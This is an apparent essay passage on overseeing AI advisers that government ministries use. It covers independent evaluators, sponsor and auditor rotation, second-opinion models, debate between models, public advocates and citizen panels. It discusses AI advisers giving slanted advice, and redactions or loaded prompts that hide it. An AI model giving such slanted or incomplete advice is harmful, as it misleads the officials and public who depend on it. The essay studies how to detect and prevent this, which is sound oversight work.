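Being paid by the company under evaluation creates the same dependence that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.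 Transluce avoids the problem by taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, but a nonprofit can do that only while somebody else pays its staff. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's project, whose main audience is OpenAI's researchers, looks a lot like contract work.

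A government buying an AI adviser can ask for better terms than these while it is still choosing between suppliers. It could make access for testers a condition of the contract, so that the developer can't withdraw it halfway through, and let the national auditor assign and pay the testers. Developers will still insist on redactions, sometimes with good reason. Under Transluce's agreement, the complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board even when the public sees a shortened one. Similarly, the complete report on a ministry's adviser should go to the national auditor, who can judge whether a deleted passage protected a trade secret or hid evidence of slanted advice.

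## Terms, rotation and second opinions

A national auditor who reads a developer's full reports will get to know the company well, and so will the sponsor. Experience makes both better at their jobs, but it also gives the developer time to win them over. A government can limit this risk by replacing people or software after a fixed period, whatever their performance, or by also getting advice from another source.

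### Why favours take time

A sponsor who hides a slant in return for a later favour can't sue if the favour never arrives, so they have to trust the developer. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) models capture as the result of repeated dealings between an interest group and an agency. The long-run result depends on how much the politicians, the regulator and the firm care about the future, and on what each knows. Martimort also used the model to explain why hidden payments carry an extra cost, which Laffont and Tirole had represented with a single number.

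A much simpler calculation than Martimort's shows why repetition matters. Suppose the sponsor's silence on each decision is worth R to the developer, which promises a favour worth b afterwards. If the developer breaks its promise, it saves b, but the sponsor never helps again. Let d be the chance that the two will deal with each other over another decision. The developer then expects to gain d(R − b)/(1 − d) from all later decisions if it keeps its word, so it will do so only when:

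d(R − b)/(1 − d) ≥ b, which simplifies to b ≤ dR

If silence is worth €100,000 and there is a 90% chance of another decision, the sponsor can trust a promise of up to €90,000. If the chance is 20%, the limit falls to €20,000, and a sponsor who wants €50,000 to take the risk will refuse.

Replacing sponsors helps less than this suggests, because the developer stays and can build a reputation. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, find that a firm may prefer to reward lenient regulators with jobs instead of bribes, because everyone can see the jobs and know that the firm keeps its promises. A new sponsor whose predecessor now has a good job at the developer can expect the same reward without having dealt with the developer for years. Rotation therefore works best with a cooling-off period before former sponsors can join the developer.

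### Rotation in the laboratory

In 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff in posts at risk of corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea with a game whose instructions never mentioned bribery. A firm could offer an official up to nine talers, the experiment's currency. The official received three times any amount they accepted, then chose between two options. The honest option paid each player 36 talers. The harmful one paid the firm 56 and the official 30, and cost each of the 16 other participants three. If the official accepted six talers and chose the harmful option, each player ended up with 48 after the firm paid a small fee for making the offer. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings.

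Abbink had 54 participants play 30 rounds, with a new random pairing each time, and compared them with 18 pairs from an earlier experiment who had stayed together throughout. With new pairings, the average offer fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and officials made the harmful choice in 14.3% of rounds instead of 43.3%. Officials were also less likely to return the favour when they received an offer. Some bribery continued, even though a purely selfish official would have taken the money and chosen the honest option.

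Later experiments had broadly similar results. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned fewer favours to strangers than to regular partners. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020), rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but it led officials to accept fewer of them and make fewer harmful decisions.

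These experiments are good evidence that repeated dealings support bribery, but a poor guide to how long a term should be. Abbink's players usually met someone new every couple of minutes. A sponsor who speaks to the developer weekly will have done so about 150 times by the end of a three-year term, which is much closer to the experiment's fixed pairs than to its strangers. Assigning testers at random, as in Gujarat, resembles the experiment more closely. Abbink also left out the cost of training new officials.

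### Replacing company auditors

Many countries require companies to change auditors, so auditing provides real-world evidence on rotation. The European Union limits an audit firm to ten years with the same listed company, bank or insurer. The limit can rise to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or to 24 if two firms share the audit, according to FM Magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014). In the United States, the firm can keep the client indefinitely, but the partner who leads the audit must step down after five years and stay away for another five.

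*A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) covers 128 studies. Of these, 43 assessed rotation positively, 41 negatively and 33 neutrally, and 11 had mixed results. This count is a crude guide because the studies measured different things under different laws, but a large and general benefit would probably have produced a less even split.

The most detailed American evidence comes from *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), which used confidential data held by the US audit regulator to follow 3,333 clients of six large firms through 3,852 changes of partner from 2008 to 2014. On average, the paper found no decline in audit quality over a partner's five years, and little sign that a new partner noticed more. New partners spent extra hours learning about the client. Five years may be too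 short for a partner to become complacent, in which case the limit is working. Strict oversight and the threat of lawsuits might also have kept partners careful regardless of the limit.

By contrast, Lennox, Wu and Zhang's *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* found that audits in China were better in the years immediately before and after a compulsory change of partner. An outgoing partner may be more careful when a successor is about to read the files.

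Italy has required companies to change audit firms since 1975, and two studies suggest the rule has both drawbacks and a benefit. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that new firms worked 17% more hours in their first year, yet the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years than later. They concluded that the evidence did not support compulsory rotation. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, found that auditors who served three-year terms and could be reappointed twice became stricter in their last term, when they could not be reappointed.

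Both studies found that auditors did better work late in the relationship. If they improve because they learn, they should stay longer, but if they improve because they have stopped trying to please the client, they should never have been eligible for reappointment. A single long term with no renewal would suit both explanations, and governments should consider it first for sponsors.

### The case against short terms

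A short term can also make officials timid. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, studied American state commissions that regulate electricity prices. When a company's costs fall, the commission should open a review and cut the company's prices. The theory of capture suggests that commissioners with longer terms will do this less often, because companies have more time to win them over.

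Leaver found the opposite. Reviews were about six percentage points more likely under six-year terms than under five-year terms, and the difference was larger when costs were low. An extra year was also associated with savings of around $20 a year for the average household. Leaver controlled for other differences between states and companies, but the terms were not assigned at random.

Leaver's explanation is that companies complain loudly when a commissioner is wrongly tough but keep quiet when one is wrongly generous. Less able commissioners who will soon need another job therefore avoid tough decisions, because only those can expose their mistakes. A sponsor has the same problem, since the developer will protest and the minister will be annoyed if the sponsor suspends an AI adviser without good reason, but probably nobody will notice if the sponsor lets a slanted one continue.

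Politicians can also use transfers to control officials. Iyer and Mani (2012), in *Traveling Agents*, traced the careers of 2,802 officers in India's senior civil service. Politicians in an Indian state can't dismiss or demote these officers, but they can move one from the finance department to youth affairs, which most officers would see as a demotion. Between 1980 and 2004, an officer had a 53% chance of a transfer in any year and stayed in a post for 16 months on average, though the official recommendation was three to five years. When a new chief minister took office, the chance of a transfer rose by about five percentage points, and most of the extra moves came within four months.

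This is strong evidence that politicians use transfers for control, but weaker evidence that they punish independence itself. Officers who did best in the entrance process were transferred less often after a political change, perhaps because any government found them useful. In the state of Uttar Pradesh, officers from the same caste as the chief minister's party base were more likely to get important posts. When the national government consulted states on a minimum tenure of two years for district officers, ten refused outright.

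A sponsor therefore needs a leaving date that nobody can bring forward for convenience. The minister should be able to remove a sponsor early only for serious misconduct or neglect, and should have to give the parliamentary committee written reasons. The sponsor should know from the start that they will return to a post of at least equal rank. A term that outlasts the government carries a risk. *Regulatory Inertia* (2003) argues that regulators who are independent of politicians have more room to collude with interest groups. The same independence makes it harder for a new government to push policy towards its own preferences. For a sponsor, that protection is probably worth the risk, as long as an auditor repeats the tests.

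### What to rotate

A government can rotate the sponsor, the author of the system prompt, the developer or the model. Each change removes only some sources of slant.

| What changes | What it could remove | What would survive | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Silence that rests on favours or friendship | A slant in the model, prompt or documents | Months of learning |
| Author of the system prompt | Loaded instructions | A slant in the model or documents | A few days of drafting and a new test |
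| Developer | A slant from training, and old ties with staff | Any prompt or documents the ministry carries over | Moving the whole system |
| Model | Faults peculiar to one version | The developer's interests | A new test, and possibly lost evidence |

Changing the author of the prompt brings the most benefit for the effort. Every few years, somebody who has never seen the old prompt could write a new one from the adviser's published purpose. Comparing the two prompts would show which instructions the purpose doesn't explain. In the imaginary transport ministry, the new author would have no obvious reason to write the line about giving extra weight to experience.

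A new sponsor should come from a different office where possible. *Fresh‐look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) found evidence that a new audit firm takes a fresh look, and suggests that a new partner within the same firm may have less freedom to do so. But a handover between close colleagues isn't always harmful. CUHK Business School's *Does Guanxi Among Auditors Defeat the Purpose of Auditor Rotation?* describes a study of 4,257 handovers in China, in which audit firms tended to choose successors who had worked closely with the outgoing partner. The study found no loss of quality, and those successors were more willing to issue warnings about a client's accounts.

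Former sponsors should not return. Chinese auditors can go back to a client after two years, and *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* found that those who did tended to treat former clients more favourably. In the EU, a break of less than four years doesn't restart an audit firm's ten-year limit, according to guidelines by CEAOB, a committee of European audit regulators.

Replacing the developer is the most expensive option and the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the transport ministry replaces Company B's product with one from Company C, and both run on Model M. The ministry gets a new interface and a new contract but keeps any slant from Model M's original training. The tender should therefore require bidders to name the underlying model and announce any change to it.

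A different model will still give slanted advice if the ministry copies over a slanted prompt or an incomplete document library, since the same prompt can work equally well on models from different companies. The ministry should write a new prompt before it switches models, and keep the old system available so that auditors can query it.

Switching developers might cost the ministry €300,000 to adapt the new model, €39,000 for a full matched-pair test, €150,000 to run both systems for three months and €80,000 to train staff. That comes to €569,000, almost a third of the invented €1.8 million contract. The current developer can work out this figure and could raise its price by nearly that much before the ministry would save money by leaving.

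Rotation is also unlikely to bring in many new companies. The EU hoped its ten-year limit would give smaller audit firms a chance. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* estimates that the limit did little or nothing to reduce the dominance of large firms. ECMI's *Study on the Audit Directive* found that the reform made auditors more independent, but smaller firms were less likely to bid for the audits of complex companies or win them. A government that must replace its AI developer will probably move among the same few companies, each of which can expect to get the contract back eventually. Regular open tenders, with a right to leave, seem better than a compulsory change of developer.

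The ministry doesn't need a rule for rotating model versions, because developers already replace them every few months. Controlling those changes is more important than adding to them.

### A schedule for three sponsors

Suppose the transport ministry has separate AI advisers for roads, railways and ports, each with one sponsor who serves three years. If all three sponsors started and left together, the ministry would have no experienced sponsor every three years. It can avoid this by giving the first road sponsor a one-year term and the first railway sponsor two years.

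| Year | Roads | Railways | Ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (new) | B (new) | C (new) |
| 2 | D (new) | B | C |
| 3 | D | E (new) | C |
| 4 | D | E | F (new) |
| 5 | G (new) | E | F |
| 6 | G | H (new) | F |

From the second year on, two of the three sponsors always have at least a year's experience, and they can help the newcomer or question the newcomer's work. A developer that supplies all three advisers has to win over a new sponsor every year. The one-year post should go to an official who already knows the system, since a beginner would spend most of the year learning it.

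Staggering terms spreads the learning out but doesn't shorten it. If the job takes nine months to learn, a three-year term loses 25% of its time (9 ÷ 36) and a six-year term loses 12.5% (9 ÷ 72). Large American audit firms reduce this loss by having the next partner shadow the current one. If three months of shadowing cut the learning time after taking the post to six months, the loss would fall to about 17% of a three-year term or 8% of a six-year term, though the ministry would pay two people for those three months.

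The timing of the sponsor's term relative to the developer's contract also matters. Italy limits audit firms to nine years and partners to seven, so some partners take over a client knowing they will soon have to leave. EUTRUST's *When Auditor Rotation Creates a Short Horizon* summarises research from 2026 that links these short stays to lower audit quality, perhaps because such partners have less reason to learn about the client. A ministry with three-year sponsors and five-year contracts would have a similar problem, because when the first contract ended, the second sponsor would have only one year left to understand the new one.

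Six-year terms and six-year contracts that start three years apart would work better. Each sponsor would spend three years with one contract and three with the next, and a new sponsor would never arrive at the same time as a new system. If the developer changed at each tender, no sponsor would deal with the same company for more than three years. Learning the second system might take another three months, which would raise the loss to about 17% of the term. If the same developer kept winning, a sponsor would deal with it for all six years, so the auditor should look especially closely at a renewal.

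The evidence on auditors and electricity regulators favours a single term of five or six years over one of three years. No one has tested either length on sponsors of AI advisers. A ministry that can't protect its sponsor from the minister may gain little from a longer term.

### A second AI adviser

Rotation gives a minister a new source of advice every few years. The ministry can also consult several sources at once, starting with another developer's model.

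Agreement between two AI advisers is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of many language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Test questions have known answers, unlike most questions for a minister, but these results are a good reason to doubt that models err independently.

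Suppose each of two advisers wrongly favours the private contractor in 10% of close cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1% of them. If the second repeats half of the first one's errors, both are wrong in 5%. A minister who assumed independence and treated agreement as near-proof would be misled five times as often as expected. Disagreement is more useful, because the sponsor can use it to identify which cases a person should examine.

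### An adviser that argues the opposite case

The ministry could also instruct a second adviser to make the best case against the first one's recommendation. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in 2024. Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a text the judge couldn't read. They could support their claims with verified quotations from the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the text nor the debate.

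That is a large improvement in a situation rather like that of a minister, who hasn't read the files either. But each question had a correct answer in the text. Whether a region should pay more for better rural roads is partly a question of values, so advisers debating it can't settle it by finding the right quotation. The more persuasive adviser might also win with a bad argument.

Research on human groups suggests that an AI adviser instructed to disagree may also be less useful than a sincere critic. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who sincerely disagreed with a group stimulated more and better ideas than people playing devil's advocate. An AI told to disagree is always playing a role, and a minister who knows this may treat its objections as a formality. It would still be useful for finding objections that a human critic could adopt and defend.

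### A public advocate with access to the record

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stronger form of opposition in their 1991 article on "tripartism". They wanted to give a public interest group the right to see everything the regulator sees, to take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and to take the company to court on the same terms as the regulator. A company that wanted a quiet favour would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator.

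In the transport ministry, a roadworkers' union or a motorists' association might hold this role for the road adviser. It would read the full log in confidence and attend meetings with the developer, and it could ask a court to suspend the adviser. Outsiders can already complain about published entries in the register, but an advocate could object while officials were still changing the prompt.

Ayres and Braithwaite argued mostly from game theory, so their work is stronger as an argument than as evidence of results. They also recognised that a company could capture the advocate, and wanted groups to compete for the role so that a complacent one could lose it. This is a real concern, since many patient and consumer representatives on FDA committees belonged to groups that took money from drug companies. A union would have its own interest, because its members might lose jobs under private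 maintenance. The committee should choose advocates for fixed terms and require them to publish their funding. An advocate with a declared interest can still be a good critic if someone else makes the decision.

### Citizens chosen by lot

Ancient Athens chose the 500 members of its council by lot for one-year terms, and nobody could serve more than twice. This made it hard to cultivate future councillors, because nobody knew who they would be.

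The same logic applies to a small panel that reviews an AI adviser. Suppose 10% of the public has some tie to the road industry. If the auditor draws 12 people at random, the chance that at least seven have such a tie is about one in 20,000. The panel could spend a weekend comparing 20 of the adviser's full answers with the summaries that reached the minister, and then disband. Its members wouldn't need to understand language models to notice that a summary had left out the cost of supervision.

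Citizens' panels have handled harder subjects, including abortion. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had 99 members, chosen to resemble the adult population. In 2017, 64% of the members who voted on the question supported access to abortion without restriction as to reasons. A year later, 66% of voters in a referendum chose to remove the constitutional ban. This suggests a panel can reflect public values reasonably well, though it isn't evidence that a panel would notice a slant in technical advice.

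Whoever runs the panel can still influence it. In 2018 the Irish organisers found that a recruiter had chosen seven replacement members without following the random procedure. People who accept an invitation may also differ from those who decline, and members depend on the experts and papers the organisers give them. The national auditor should therefore draw the names and choose the 20 answers at random, and the public advocate should be able to add evidence. Citizens are also well placed to advise on what the adviser should value, such as how much extra cost is acceptable to keep a village connected in winter. The minister would still have to decide and answer for the choice.

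### The convenient opinion

More opinions give a sponsor more to choose from. If two independent advisers each have a 30% chance of recommending private maintenance, the chance that at least one does is 51%. If the second adviser is instead told to argue against the first, the chance that one of them argues for private maintenance rises to 100%, because the second will do so whenever the first prefers the public workforce. A sponsor could then quote only that argument and truthfully say that an AI adviser had made it.

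The ministry can prevent this by deciding in advance which decisions need a second opinion, for example all those worth more than €10 million. The software should then send the same question to both advisers and log both answers before anyone reads either. The register entry should include every opinion and the instructions that produced it, so that readers can tell a recommendation from an assigned argument. A minister may reject all the opinions but should have to give a reason.

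The minister's summary needs the same protection, since few ministers will read four opinions in full. The policy director could write the main summary, and the public advocate could add a paragraph of fixed length that nobody in the ministry may edit. In the invented register entry, the advocate could have mentioned the €5 million for supervision that the summary left out.
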